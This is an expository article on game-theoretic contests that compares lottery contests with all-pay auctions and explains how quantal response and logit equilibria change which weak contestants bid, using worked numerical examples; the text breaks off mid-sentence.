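# Quantal response and logit equilibria in contests, and how they change who takes part

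## Contests, Nash equilibrium and who stays out

In economics and game theory, a contest is a game in which players spend resources that they do not get back, each hoping to win a prize. Three employees who work unpaid evenings to win a single promotion are in a contest, because only one gets the job but all three lose their evenings. *All-Pay Auctions with Two Heterogenous Prizes and Partially Asymmetric Players* (Sela, Levi and colleagues, 2021) lists promotions as an example, along with students competing for grades and athletes competing for medals. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) adds drug companies racing for the exclusive right to sell a new medicine, parties spending on an election campaign, and Bitcoin miners, who use computing power to compete for a reward that goes only to the first to solve a puzzle.

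Nash equilibrium, the standard tool for predicting behaviour in a contest, is a set of strategies in which each player's choice is an exact best response to the others'. When the players are unequal, it often predicts that the weaker ones make no effort. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used this prediction to explain why few parties lobby for politically awarded prizes, and why they spend little relative to what the prizes are worth.

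Quantal response equilibrium drops the assumption that players always choose their best response. Players are more likely to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones, so a contestant who would stay out in Nash equilibrium will bid some of the time. Logit equilibrium is the usual form. How much this changes participation depends on what that contestant stands to lose by bidding, which depends on the rule that picks the winner.

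### Two rules for picking the winner

Write xᵢ for the bid of player i, where a bid can be money, time or effort, and Vᵢ for what the prize is worth to that player. A contest success function is the rule that turns all the bids into each player's probability of winning. In the lottery contest, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, a player's chance of winning equals that player's share of the total bids, as if each unit bought one raffle ticket. The expected payoff of player i among N players is

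Vᵢ · xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) − xᵢ

The bid at the end comes off whether the player wins or loses.

In the all-pay auction the highest bid wins for certain, and everyone still pays. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1990), in *The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, picture a public auction of a dollar: each bidder puts money in an envelope, the seller keeps the contents of every envelope, and the dollar goes to whoever put in the most. In the published version, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, write the payoff of player i as

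- Vᵢ − xᵢ if player i bids more than everyone else,
- Vᵢ/m − xᵢ if player i ties for the highest bid with m − 1 others,
- −xᵢ if anyone bids more.

The lottery contest and the all-pay auction belong to one family, in which the chance of winning is proportional to the bid raised to some power r. As He and colleagues note, r = 1 gives the lottery contest, and the all-pay auction's winner-take-all rule is the limit as r grows without bound. Outcome noise, the randomness in who wins once the bids are fixed, changes with r. It is substantial in the lottery contest and absent from the all-pay auction, except when bids tie.

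The analysis below assumes that players know how much the others value the prize and care only about expected payoffs. A difference in values can also represent a difference in ability. A player who finds each unit of effort twice as burdensome behaves exactly like one who values the prize half as much, so "weak" can describe either player.

### The Nash bid among equals

Suppose that all N players in a lottery contest value the prize at V. Take one of them, who bids x while the others bid Y in total. One more unit raises this player's expected winnings by V·Y/(x + Y)² and costs 1. The gain shrinks as x grows, so the best bid is the one at which gain and cost are equal:

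V·Y / (x + Y)² = 1

If everyone bids the same amount, then Y = (N − 1)x and x + Y = Nx. Substituting these gives V(N − 1)/(N²x) = 1, and therefore

x = (N − 1)V / N²

For a prize of 100, two players bid 25 each and four players bid 18.75 each. Total bids come to (N − 1)V/N. Dissipation, meaning total bids as a fraction of the prize, is thus one half with two players and three quarters with four, and it approaches one as the field grows. Each player keeps an expected payoff of V/N², which is small in a crowded contest but never negative, so among equals nobody stays out. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, obtain the same bid as one case of a wider family of contests. They also show that the equilibrium is unique, which rules out a second one in which some of the equals sit idle. (People in laboratory contests tend to bid more than this, a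 pattern for which Sheremeta surveys the explanations.)

### When even the first unit does not pay

When players value the prize differently, the same comparison of gain and cost determines who bids. Suppose a player values the prize at Vᵢ and bids nothing while the others bid Y in total. A very small bid would raise the player's chance of winning by about 1/Y per unit, which is worth Vᵢ/Y. If Vᵢ is no larger than Y, the first unit brings in no more than it costs, and every later unit brings in less than the first. The exclusion rule for lottery contests is therefore that a player bids nothing when the prize is worth no more to that player than the total the others bid. Cornes and Hartley use the term "dropout value" for the level of total bids at which a player stops bidding, which in the lottery contest is Vᵢ.

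For players who do bid, rearranging the condition for the best bid gives a convenient formula. If X is the total of all bids, then

player i's share of the total = 1 − X/Vᵢ

The shares must add up to one, which determines X. With k active players (those who bid a positive amount), X equals k − 1 divided by the sum of 1/V over those players. We can find k by starting with the two highest-value players and adding others in order of value until the next player's value does not exceed the total that those already in would bid. *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants* (Stein, 2002) and *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang, 2002) solve the lottery contest for any number of unequal players. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives a recent version in which bidding costs also differ.

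Three players value a prize at 100, 60 and 30. If only Players 1 and 2 bid, their bids total 1/(1/100 + 1/60) = 37.5. Player 1's share of that total is 1 − 37.5/100, or 62.5 per cent, so Player 1 bids about 23.4. Player 2 bids the remaining 37.5 per cent, about 14.1. Player 3 stays out because 30 is less than the total of 37.5. The result matches the three-player condition in Díaz-García and colleagues. With equal bidding costs, the weakest player is inactive when 1/V₃ is at least 1/V₁ + 1/V₂, and here 0.033 exceeds 0.027.

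Player 3 is fairly close to taking part, though. A small bid would return 30/37.5 = 0.80 in expected winnings per unit bid, a loss of 0.20. If the prize were worth 40 to Player 3, three players would be active in equilibrium, and Player 3 would bid about 1.2 and win roughly one time in thirty.

### Why only two players bid in the all-pay auction

The all-pay auction has no equilibrium in fixed bids. A rival who knew the leader's bid would bid either just above it or zero, and if the rival bid zero, the leader would want to cut the winning bid to almost nothing. Players therefore have to randomise. If the players value the prize at 100, 60 and 30, Player 1 draws a bid uniformly from 0 to 60. Player 2 bids zero with probability 0.4 and otherwise draws uniformly from the same range.

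Neither player can gain by deviating. If Player 2 bids x, she beats Player 1 with probability x/60, so her expected winnings are x and she breaks even at every bid. If Player 1 bids x, he beats Player 2 with probability (40 + x)/100, so his expected winnings are 40 + x, and he keeps 40 on average after paying any bid. In general, Player 2 bids zero with probability (V₁ − V₂)/V₁, so a rival whose value is closer to the favourite's bids zero less often.

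Player 3 has to outbid both rivals to win. A bid of 30 would do so with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, giving expected winnings of 10.5 and an expected loss of 19.5. Very small bids lose about 0.80 per unit bid, four times the rate in the lottery contest. The two equilibria compare as follows.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize | 100 | 60 | 30 | |
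| **Lottery contest** | | | | |
| Bid | 23.4 | 14.1 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Chance of winning | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 | |
| Expected payoff | 39.1 | 8.4 | 0 | |
| **All-pay auction** | | | | |
| Probability of a positive bid | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Average bid, zeros included | 30 | 18 | 0 | 48 |
| Chance of winning | 70% | 30% | 0 | |
| Expected payoff | 40 | 0 | 0 | |

Adding more contestants with values below 60 would not change the all-pay auction. Hillman and Riley first stated this result, and Baye and colleagues proved it rigorously in their working paper.

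1. Nobody except Player 1 would bid above V₂, since such a bid costs more than the prize is worth to them. Player 1 can therefore secure a payoff of practically V₁ − V₂ by bidding a hair more than V₂.
2. Player 1 sometimes bids close to zero, and those bids must earn as much as any other. They can do so only if every rival bids exactly zero part of the time. A zero bid wins nothing against Player 1, so every rival's expected payoff is zero.
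3. Now suppose that someone from third place down does bid, and let s be the highest bid that any of them makes. Whoever makes it must break even there.
4. Player 2 could bid s as well. At that bid Player 2 would beat everyone from third place down and would have only Player 1 left to worry about, so Player 2 would win at least as often as the weaker player does. The prize is also worth more to Player 2, who would then make a profit. That contradicts the zero payoff in step 2, so no such bid exists.

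The two strongest players bid so hard that Player 2 only just breaks even, so anyone weaker would lose money by competing.

In the lottery contest, by contrast, a small bid gives a player a small chance of winning even when others have bid far more. A player therefore bids if their value exceeds the total of their rivals' bids, which can hold for several players. With values of 100, 90, 80 and 70, all four players bid, at about 23.4, 19.0, 13.6 and 6.6 respectively. In an all-pay auction with the same values, the players at 80 and 70 never bid. Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2012), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests*, describe this as a trade-off between competitive pressure and entry. The all-pay auction's rule itself creates the pressure and keeps the field small, whereas the lottery contest's softer rule creates pressure by drawing in more players.

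The limit of two active players requires strictly different values. When one player is strongest and several others tie for second place, Baye and colleagues find a continuum of equilibria, some with only two active players and some in which every tied player bids part of the time. The limit also requires that players can be ranked unambiguously. Siegel (2008), in *All-Pay Contests*, shows that with m identical prizes at most m + 1 players take part if their costs are strictly ordered. He also gives an example with one prize and three active firms. The third firm's reputation makes modest lobbying cheap for it, but it pays more than its rivals for intense lobbying, so it is neither stronger nor weaker than they are at every level of lobbying. Siegel (2012) shows that hidden information about rivals is neither necessary nor sufficient to bring in additional players.

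The "exclusion principle" in the literature is different from the exclusion rule above. Under this principle, the organiser of an all-pay auction can raise total bids by barring the strongest contestants beforehand. Fang proves that the principle does not hold for the lottery contest.

### Three measures of participation

"More participation" can mean at least three things: more players have some chance of being active, the expected number of active players is higher, or the weak players spend more. The expected number of active players is the sum of every player's probability of making a positive bid. An increase in one of these measures doesn't imply an increase in the others.

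In the example with values of 100, 60 and 30, only Players 1 and 2 might bid under either rule. The expected number of active players is 2 in the lottery contest but only 1.6 in the all-pay auction, because Player 2 stays out 40% of the time. Yet Player 2 spends more on average in the all-pay auction, 18 against 14.1. Which contest is better at drawing in the weaker of the two therefore depends on whether participation is measured by the number of active players, which favors the lottery contest, or by spending, which favors the all-pay auction.

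An example from Baye and colleagues shows that expected participation can be higher in one equilibrium of a contest than in another while total bids are lower. Three players in an all-pay auction have values of 2, 1 and 1. In one equilibrium, only one of the two weaker players ever bids, the expected number of active players is 1.5, and total bids average 0.75. In another, both weaker players bid some of the time. The expected number of active players rises to about 1.59, and the weaker players' combined spending rises from 0.25 to about 0.28, but total bids fall to about 0.72 because the strong player bids less.

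This distinction matters more when choice is noisy. If every option has positive probability, as in a logit equilibrium, every player is a possible bidder. A list of possible bidders therefore can't be used to distinguish a contest in which weak players compete in earnest from one in which they occasionally make a token bid, but the expected number of active players and the weak players' spending can. Where players decide separately whether to enter, with a sure payoff for staying out, the number of entrants is another measure, because an entrant may still bid nothing.

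## The logit rule and quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced quantal response equilibrium by applying statistical models of individual choice to games. "Quantal" means that people choose among separate options, such as routes to work. The models came from psychology experiments in which people had to say which of two lights was brighter. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe how people rarely get this wrong when one light is much brighter but do little better than chance when the two are nearly equal. One way to model this is to assume people perceive the true brightness plus a random error. In a game, an option's expected payoff takes the place of a light's brightness.

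### From random payoffs to choice probabilities

Suppose that a player has several options and that option j has expected payoff πⱼ, given what the player believes the others will do. In McKelvey and Palfrey's definition, every option's expected payoff gets a random term, and the player picks the option with the highest sum. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, write the sum as

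πⱼ + εⱼ/λ

Here εⱼ is the random draw and λ is the precision. A high λ shrinks the random terms, so the player nearly always chooses the option with the highest expected payoff, while at a low λ the choice depends mostly on the random terms. The probability of choosing option j is the probability that its sum is the highest. The quantal response function maps a player's expected payoffs to these probabilities.

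The definition allows many kinds of noise, so the model is testable only with some restriction on the noise. Most applications assume that the noise terms are independent draws from the extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, for which the probability of a draw below z is exp(−e^(−z)). The choice probabilities then follow in three steps.

1. Suppose that option j's own draw is z. Option j beats option k if εₖ is below z + λ(πⱼ − πₖ). The probability of that is exp(−e^(−z) · e^(λ(πₖ − πⱼ))).
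2. Because the draws are independent, the probability that option j beats every other option is the product of these terms. Multiplying by the density of z itself, e^(−z) · exp(−e^(−z)), gives e^(−z) · exp(−S·e^(−z)), where S is the sum of e^(λ(πₖ − πⱼ)) over all options k, including j.
3. Integrating over every possible z gives 1/S.

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(λπⱼ) produces the logit response:

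probability of option j = exp(λπⱼ) / [exp(λπ₁) + exp(λπ₂) + … + exp(λπ_J)]

Normally distributed noise leads to the probit rule instead, which has a similar shape but no such compact formula.

In a contest, a player can often bid any amount from zero up to some limit B. The sum in the denominator then becomes an integral, and the formula gives a density of bids:

f(x) = exp(λπ(x)) / ∫₀ᴮ exp(λπ(y)) dy

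Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014), in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, use this version for the lottery contest. They note that the standard derivation requires separate options, so they treat the continuous formula as a convenience and do their calculations on a grid of possible bids. Differentiating the density gives f′(x) = λ·f(x)·π′(x), so the density rises and falls with the expected payoff. In a lottery contest, each extra unit bid adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. Lim and colleagues conclude from this that the density has a single peak, whatever the player believes about the others' bids.

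### What λ measures

With two options, the logit rule depends only on the gap between their expected payoffs. If the better option is ahead by Δ, the probability of choosing it is

1 / (1 + exp(−λΔ))

With a gap of 10 and λ = 0.1, this is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. The probability is the same whether the options are worth 10 and 0 or 110 and 100. An older rule, due to the psychologist Duncan Luce, instead sets the choice probabilities in proportion to the payoffs themselves, so options worth 6 and 2 have probabilities of 75% and 25%. Adding 10 to both payoffs changes those probabilities to 57% and 43%, although the player's incentives are the same. Luce's rule also doesn't work when payoffs are negative, as they often are in contests.

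Doubling the stakes changes logit choices. If the gap rises from 10 to 20 and λ stays at 0.1, the player's chance of choosing the worse option falls from 27% to 12%. With a gap of 40, it is below 2%. Errors become rarer because the noise does not grow with the stakes. Each random term ε/λ has a standard deviation of about 1.28/λ, or 12.8 here, regardless of the sums involved.

The product λΔ must be a pure number, so λ is measured in units of one over the payoff. If the gap of 10 is in euros, then λ = 0.1 means 0.1 per euro. Counting the same money in cents changes the gap to 1,000 and λ to 0.001, and the player still chooses the better option 73% of the time. More generally, Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, prove that rescaling everyone's payoffs leaves the set of possible logit equilibria unchanged and only changes the value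 of λ that goes with each one.

Estimates of λ from two experiments can therefore be compared only if they are expressed in the same unit. For contests, a convenient measure is λ times the value of the prize. A contest with a prize of 100 and λ = 0.1 has the same logit equilibria as one with a prize of 1 and λ = 10, provided that the range of bids shrinks in proportion to the prize.

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, regard this dependence on scale as a problem in principle, because utility has no natural unit and two equally valid descriptions of the same preferences therefore give different predictions at the same λ. They add that the model still makes sense if people play differently when more money is at stake.

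### Making beliefs match behaviour

The logit rule gives a player's response to fixed beliefs about the others. In a contest the others are choosing noisily too, and their noise affects what each bid is worth. Quantal response equilibrium requires every player to respond noisily to correct beliefs about the others' noisy play. (Cognitive hierarchy models drop the requirement that beliefs be correct.)

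For example, three equal players compete in a lottery contest for a prize of 100, and each can bid only 10 or 30. If each bids 30 with probability p, a player's expected gain from bidding 30 instead of 10, averaged over the rivals' possible bids, is 6.67 − 7.62p. Bidding 30 earns more than bidding 10 unless both rivals bid 30, in which case it earns about 0.95 less. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, the expected gain must be zero, so p = 0.875.

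Now let the players respond noisily, with λ = 0.1. A player who expects each rival to bid 30 half the time sees a gain of 2.86 and bids 30 with probability 0.571. But the rivals reason in the same way, so one half was the wrong belief. Against rivals who bid 30 with probability 0.571, the gain is only 2.32 and the response is 0.558. Repeating the calculation brings belief and response together at 0.560, which is the logit equilibrium. It solves

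p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(6.67 − 7.62p)))

A solution to an equation like this, with p on both sides, is called a fixed point. In a larger game, the unknown is a list of probabilities, one for every option of every player, and it is a solution if the players' logit responses to it give the same list. In the three-player contest, the solution varies with λ as follows.

| λ | Probability of bidding 30 |
|---|---|
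| 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.560 |
| 1 | 0.739 |
| 10 | 0.852 |
| Infinity (Nash equilibrium) | 0.875 |

McKelvey and Palfrey prove that at least one quantal response equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many players and options. The noisy responses change continuously with beliefs, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from the set of possible choice probabilities to itself maps at least one point to itself.

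A game may have more than one logit equilibrium. When λ is low, players hardly react to each other, and the equilibrium is unique. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, finds the exact λ at which uniqueness ends in a simple coordination problem. There are two actions, and the payoff from each is minus the share of the population taking the other, so people do better by following the majority. An even split is the only equilibrium up to λ = 2, and above that there are three. At λ = 3, for instance, the share taking the first action can be 7%, 50% or 93%.

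Wang also considers games in which payoffs are linear in the others' choice probabilities, which include all two-player games, and proves that the equilibrium is unique if λ times a measure of how strongly players' choices affect payoffs is below 2. Earlier general results guaranteed uniqueness only for values of this product up to 1. Below Wang's threshold, repeated responses like those in the three-player example also converge to the equilibrium from any starting point.

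At λ = 0 payoffs have no effect, so each player chooses uniformly at random. As λ goes to infinity, every convergent sequence of logit equilibria has a Nash equilibrium as its limit, but some Nash equilibria are not the limit of any such sequence. McKelvey and Palfrey select among Nash equilibria by following a continuous path of logit equilibria that starts from uniform play at λ = 0. In almost all games this path, called the principal branch, is unique and leads to one Nash equilibrium.

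### Tracing the path by computer

Logit equilibria rarely have a closed formula, and the repeated-response method works reliably only when λ is low. In the three-player contest it fails at λ = 1. A player who expects each rival to bid 30 with probability 0.5 bids 30 with probability 0.95, and the response to 0.95 is 0.37. The sequence eventually alternates between about 0.30 and 0.99, never reaching the equilibrium probability of 0.739.

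Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, follows the path of solutions instead. The method starts from uniform play at λ = 0, where the solution is known. At each step, it uses the slope of the path at the current point to predict the next point. It then corrects the prediction with Newton's method, a standard procedure for solving equations, until the equilibrium conditions hold to the required accuracy. When the correction is quick, the next step can be longer, and when it is slow or fails, the program tries a shorter one. The path may bend back so that λ falls for a stretch, so the method measures progress along the path rather than raising λ at every step.

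The Gambit Project's *gambit-logit* program, part of a free software package for game theory, traces the principal branch in this way. Its sample output for a small game starts at λ = 0, where one player chooses each of three strategies with probability one third and the other chooses each of two with probability one half. Turocy shows that in two-player games with two options each and two strict Nash equilibria, the principal branch ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is roughly the safer one for a player who is unsure what the other will do.

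Following the principal branch to its end finds a Nash equilibrium, and no known algorithm does this efficiently for every game. Bland and Turocy report that in practice calculating expected payoffs takes most of the computing time, because every option has positive probability and a general-purpose program must consider every combination of the players' choices. With three players and 100 possible bids each, there are a million combinations.

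The structure of a contest can reduce the computation needed. In a two-player all-pay auction, the difference in expected payoff between two neighbouring bids depends only on how likely the rival is to make those two bids. Bland and Turocy say that using this fact speeds up the calculation enormously. Even without shortcuts tailored to the bidding rule, they could trace the path for a two-bidder auction with 50 possible values and 100 possible bids per value in about 20 minutes on an ordinary computer.

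To estimate λ, researchers usually search along the path for the equilibrium that makes the observed choices most probable. Some avoid computing the equilibrium by taking the frequencies in the data as the players' beliefs, calculating what each option would have earned against those frequencies, and fitting the logit rule to those payoffs. This shortcut can distort the estimate. Bland and Turocy simulated 200 sets of bids in a first-price auction, in which only the winner pays, with a true λ of 16. The median estimate was 16.1 when they computed the equilibrium and 12.9 when they used the shortcut, which made the bidders look noisier than they were. The size of the error also depended on the bidders' possible values. A researcher who uses the shortcut to compare two versions of an auction might therefore find a difference in λ caused by the method.

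### Mistakes or unobserved payoffs

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, discuss two ways to interpret the random terms. One is that the terms are players' mistakes in calculating what an option is worth, perhaps because working it out takes effort. The other is that they are real parts of the payoff that the researcher has not modelled. For example, a contestant may enjoy competing or find the task unusually tiresome that day.

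If the random terms are real payoffs, players make no mistakes, because each knows their own terms and chooses the best option. Their rivals know only the distribution of those terms. Haile and colleagues note that a quantal response equilibrium is then a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of a game with private information. This requires that the random terms be independent across players and that everyone know the basic payoffs and the distribution of the random terms.

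Both readings produce the same choice probabilities, so the frequencies of different bids can't distinguish between them. Observing the same people repeatedly can help, because errors of perception can lead someone to choose differently when the same decision comes up again, whereas lasting differences in attitudes to risk or to other players would show up as consistent habits. The readings also have different implications for welfare. A weak contestant who bids and loses money on average is worse off for bidding if the noise is a mistake, but if the noise is an unobserved payoff, the enjoyment of competing makes up for the lost money.

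Logit choice also has an equivalent form without any random payoffs. Suppose that a player chooses a set of probabilities p₁, p₂, … to maximise

expected payoff + (1/λ) × entropy

where entropy, −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when the player is certain to choose one option and highest when all options are equally likely. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one option to another must bring no gain, so πⱼ − (ln pⱼ)/λ has to be the same for every option. That makes pⱼ proportional to exp(λπⱼ), which is the logit rule.

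For options worth 10 and 0 with λ = 0.1, always choosing the better one scores 10, since its entropy is zero. An even split has an expected payoff of only 5 but scores 11.9 once the entropy term is added. The logit probabilities of 73% and 27% score 13.1, the highest possible. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) defines logit equilibrium as a situation in which every player maximises this combined score given what the others do. Bland and Turocy mention that one can read the entropy term literally, as a taste for randomising. Such a player gives up some expected payoff for variety, at a rate of 1/λ.

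### Cheap mistakes are commoner than costly ones

Under the logit rule, every option has positive probability, however bad it is. An option that pays c less than the best one is exp(−λc) times as likely to be chosen. At λ = 0.1, an option that pays 1 less is 90% as likely as the best, one that pays 10 less is 37% as likely, and one that pays 50 less is less than 1% as likely. Wright and Leyton-Brown call these "cost-proportional errors", although the probability falls exponentially as the payoff difference grows.

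Positive probabilities also make it possible to fit the model to data. In the lottery contest with values of 100, 60 and 30, Player 3 has zero probability of making a positive bid in Nash equilibrium, so a single such bid would contradict it. In a logit equilibrium, the same bid has a positive probability that depends on λ.

However, the most likely option can still be chosen rarely if there are many alternatives. Suppose that a player can stay out for a payoff of zero or make any of nine bids that each lose 5 on average. At λ = 0.1, each bid is 61% as likely as staying out, so the player stays out only 15% of the time. Adding more bids of the same kind would lower that probability further without changing anyone's incentives. If bids can be any amount in a continuous range, the probability of bidding exactly zero is zero. The predicted number of active players therefore depends partly on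 which bids the model includes, so it helps to compare that number with how much the weak players spend.

How much a weak player loses on average by bidding depends on the contest. If Player 3's rivals play their Nash strategies, a bid of 10 loses 3.7 on average in the lottery contest and 7.5 in the all-pay auction. At λ = 0.1, Player 3 is then 69% as likely to bid 10 as to bid zero in the lottery contest, and 47% as likely in the all-pay auction. In a logit equilibrium the rivals are noisy as well, which can raise or lower these losses.

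## Why weak contestants bid when bids only change the odds

In a lottery contest, even a small bid gives some chance of winning. Player 3 values the prize at 30, and the two stronger players bid 37.5 between them. If Player 3 bids 5, the chance of winning is 11.8%, which is worth 3.5, so the bid loses about 1.5 on average. In Nash equilibrium, Player 3 stays out whether the expected loss is 1.5 or 150. Under the logit rule, a bid becomes less likely as its expected loss grows, and a loss of 1.5 makes a bid only a little less likely than no bid.

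### How much a losing bid loses

If the rivals bid Y in total, a player with value V who bids x loses on average

x · (Y + x − V) / (Y + x)

The loss from bidding is small if the bid is small, and smaller still if V is close to Y. For a player exactly at the Nash cut-off, where V = Y, the loss is x²/(Y + x). With Y = 37.5, this player loses less than 0.03 by bidding 1 and about 0.6 by bidding 5. Someone just below the cut-off therefore has almost no reason to stay out rather than make a small bid.

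In any contest, a player who bids x can lose at most x. Under the logit rule, a bid of x is therefore always at least exp(−λx) times as likely as a bid of zero, however weak the player. At λ = 0.2, a bid of 5 is at least 37% as likely as a bid of zero, even if the player places no value on the prize. Some of the participation in a logit model thus has nothing to do with the contest, and it helps to know how much before attributing the rest to the rule that picks the winner.

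### One noisy reply in two contests

Suppose Player 3 can bid 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30 and responds with λ = 0.2, while Players 1 and 2, who value the prize at 100 and 60, play their Nash strategies. The table shows Player 3's prospects in the lottery contest and the all-pay auction.

| Player 3's bid | Lottery: chance of winning | Lottery: expected payoff | Lottery: probability of this bid | All-pay: chance of winning | All-pay: expected payoff | All-pay: probability of this bid |
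|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 42% | 0 | 0 | 57% |
| 5 | 11.8% | −1.5 | 31% | 3.8% | −3.9 | 26% |
| 10 | 21.1% | −3.7 | 20% | 8.3% | −7.5 | 13% |
| 20 | 34.8% | −9.6 | 6% | 20.0% | −14.0 | 3% |
| 30 | 44.4% | −16.7 | 1% | 35.0% | −19.5 | 1% |

Player 3 is active 58% of the time in the lottery contest and 43% in the all-pay auction. Average spending, including zeros, is 5.2 in the lottery and 3.6 in the auction. The difference comes mainly from small bids. In the all-pay auction, a bid of 5 wins only if Player 1 bids below 5 and Player 2 bids little or nothing, so it usually loses. The same bid wins about three times as often in the lottery contest.

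If the prize were worth nothing to Player 3, the activity rate would still be 34% in both contests. The prospect of winning thus adds about 24 percentage points in the lottery contest and 9 in the all-pay auction. Activity also depends on the player's precision, λ. At λ = 0, Player 3 picks each of the five bids equally often and is active 80% of the time under either rule. At λ = 1, the activity rate is 20% in the lottery contest and 2% in the all-pay auction. A fairly precise player still makes small bids in the lottery contest, where these mistakes lose little, but hardly ever bids in the all-pay auction.

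These figures aren't an equilibrium, because they describe one player's noisy reply to rivals who make no mistakes. The ranking of the two contests also doesn't always hold. If Player 1 values the prize at 1,000 instead of 100 and nothing else changes, Player 3 is active 51% of the time in the lottery contest and 53% in the all-pay auction. In the all-pay auction, Player 2 now bids zero 94% of the time, which usually leaves Player 3 facing only Player 1, who still spreads bids evenly between 0 and 60. In the lottery contest, Player 1 bids about 53 every time. A bid of 10 by Player 3 then loses 5.5 on average in the lottery contest and 5.3 in the all-pay auction.

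### When all three players are noisy

For a full logit equilibrium, take a simpler lottery contest in which each player can bid only 0 or 20, and nobody gets the prize if all three bid 0. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that Players 1, 2 and 3 bid 20. A player who bids 20 wins for certain against no active rivals, half the time against one and a third of the time against two. Averaging over what Players 1 and 2 might do, Player 3's chance of winning with a bid of 20 is

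1 − (p₁ + p₂)/2 + p₁p₂/3

A bid of zero earns nothing. The logit rule therefore gives

p₃ = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(30 · [1 − (p₁ + p₂)/2 + p₁p₂/3] − 20)))

with matching equations for Player 1, at a value of 100, and Player 2, at a value of 60. The solution at several levels of precision is as follows.

| λ | Player 1 active | Player 2 active | Player 3 active | Expected number of active players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
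| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 1.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 1.98 |
| Infinity (Nash equilibrium) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

At λ = 0.1, all three players bid some of the time, whereas only two do in Nash equilibrium. The expected number of active players is nevertheless slightly lower, at 1.96 instead of 2, because Player 3, the weakest, bids 31% of the time, but Player 2 stays out 32% of the time and Player 1 occasionally does too. All three bid in about one contest in five, and only one bids in 23% of contests. Total spending falls slightly, from 40 to 39.2, while Player 3's spending rises from 0 to 6.1 and Player 2's falls from 20 to 13.6.

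Noise can widen the set of players who sometimes bid without raising the average number who do. With two options, it makes players who would always bid do so less often and those who would never bid do so sometimes. Whether the total rises depends on how many players are in each group and how much each loses by a mistake. In this example, the excluded player's increase in bidding is slightly smaller than the two active players' combined decrease. If two more players with a value of 30 join, Nash equilibrium still has two active players, but the logit equilibrium at λ = 0.1 has about 2.4 on average, with each of the three weak players bidding 28% of the time. Noise is therefore more likely to increase participation when Nash equilibrium excludes many players than when it excludes only one.

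The rivals' noise also affects how much the weak player loses by bidding. If Players 1 and 2 always bid 20, Player 3 loses 10 by joining them and does so 27% of the time at λ = 0.1. In the logit equilibrium, Player 2 often stays out, so Player 3 loses only 8.2 by joining and does so 31% of the time. The rivals in this example can err only by bidding too little. If they could also bid far too much, their mistakes might discourage Player 3 instead.

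Noise in the rivals' bids helps a small bidder even when it leaves their average unchanged. In the earlier case, the rivals bid 37.5 in total and Player 3 loses 1.5 on average by bidding 5. If the rivals' total is instead 17.5 half the time and 57.5 the other half, the average is the same, but Player 3's expected loss falls to about 0.5, because the extra chance of winning when the rivals bid little outweighs the reduced chance when they bid a lot. If noise instead raised the total to a steady 60, the loss would be 2.7. A weak player in a logit equilibrium therefore benefits from variation in the rivals' bids but is hurt by any increase in their average.

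### Noise in the outcome and noise in the decision

The outcome of a lottery contest is noisy even when the players make no mistakes. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, by Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), points to a close link between this kind of noise and the logit rule. One can model a contest as a tournament in which each player's output depends on effort plus a random shock, and the highest output wins. If the shocks have the Gumbel distribution, the tournament becomes a Tullock-type contest.

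The derivation is the one that produced the logit rule. Let player i's output be r · ln xᵢ plus a Gumbel draw. The chance that this output is the highest is exp(r · ln xᵢ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all players. Since exp(r · ln xᵢ) = xᵢʳ, the result is

player i's chance of winning = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + x_Nʳ)

The exponent r sets how closely the contest's outcome follows the bids, much as λ sets how closely a player's choice follows the expected payoffs. But players know about the noise in the outcome and account for it when they bid, and they can still choose an exact best response. Noise in their decisions changes which bid they make.

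Outcome noise alone can lead weak players to bid, because it gives small bids a better chance of winning. Suppose Players 1 and 2 bid 23.4 and 14.1, their Nash bids in the lottery contest. A bid of 5 by Player 3 then wins 3.2% of the time if r = 2, 11.8% if r = 1 and 20.7% if r = 1/2. At r = 1/2, the bid returns 6.2 on average, a profit of 1.2.

As He and colleagues note, the weight a bid receives is concave in the bid when r is at most 1 and convex when r is higher. If r is below 1, the first tiny bid raises the chance of winning at an unlimited rate per unit, so every player gains by bidding something, and all of them bid in Nash equilibrium. With values of 100, 60 and 30 and r = 1/2, the Nash bids are about 12.4, 6.7 and 2.4. Player 3 wins 20% of the time and makes an average profit of 3.7. If r is above 1, a tiny bid adds almost nothing to the chance of winning, so a weak player has to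 bid a substantial amount or nothing.

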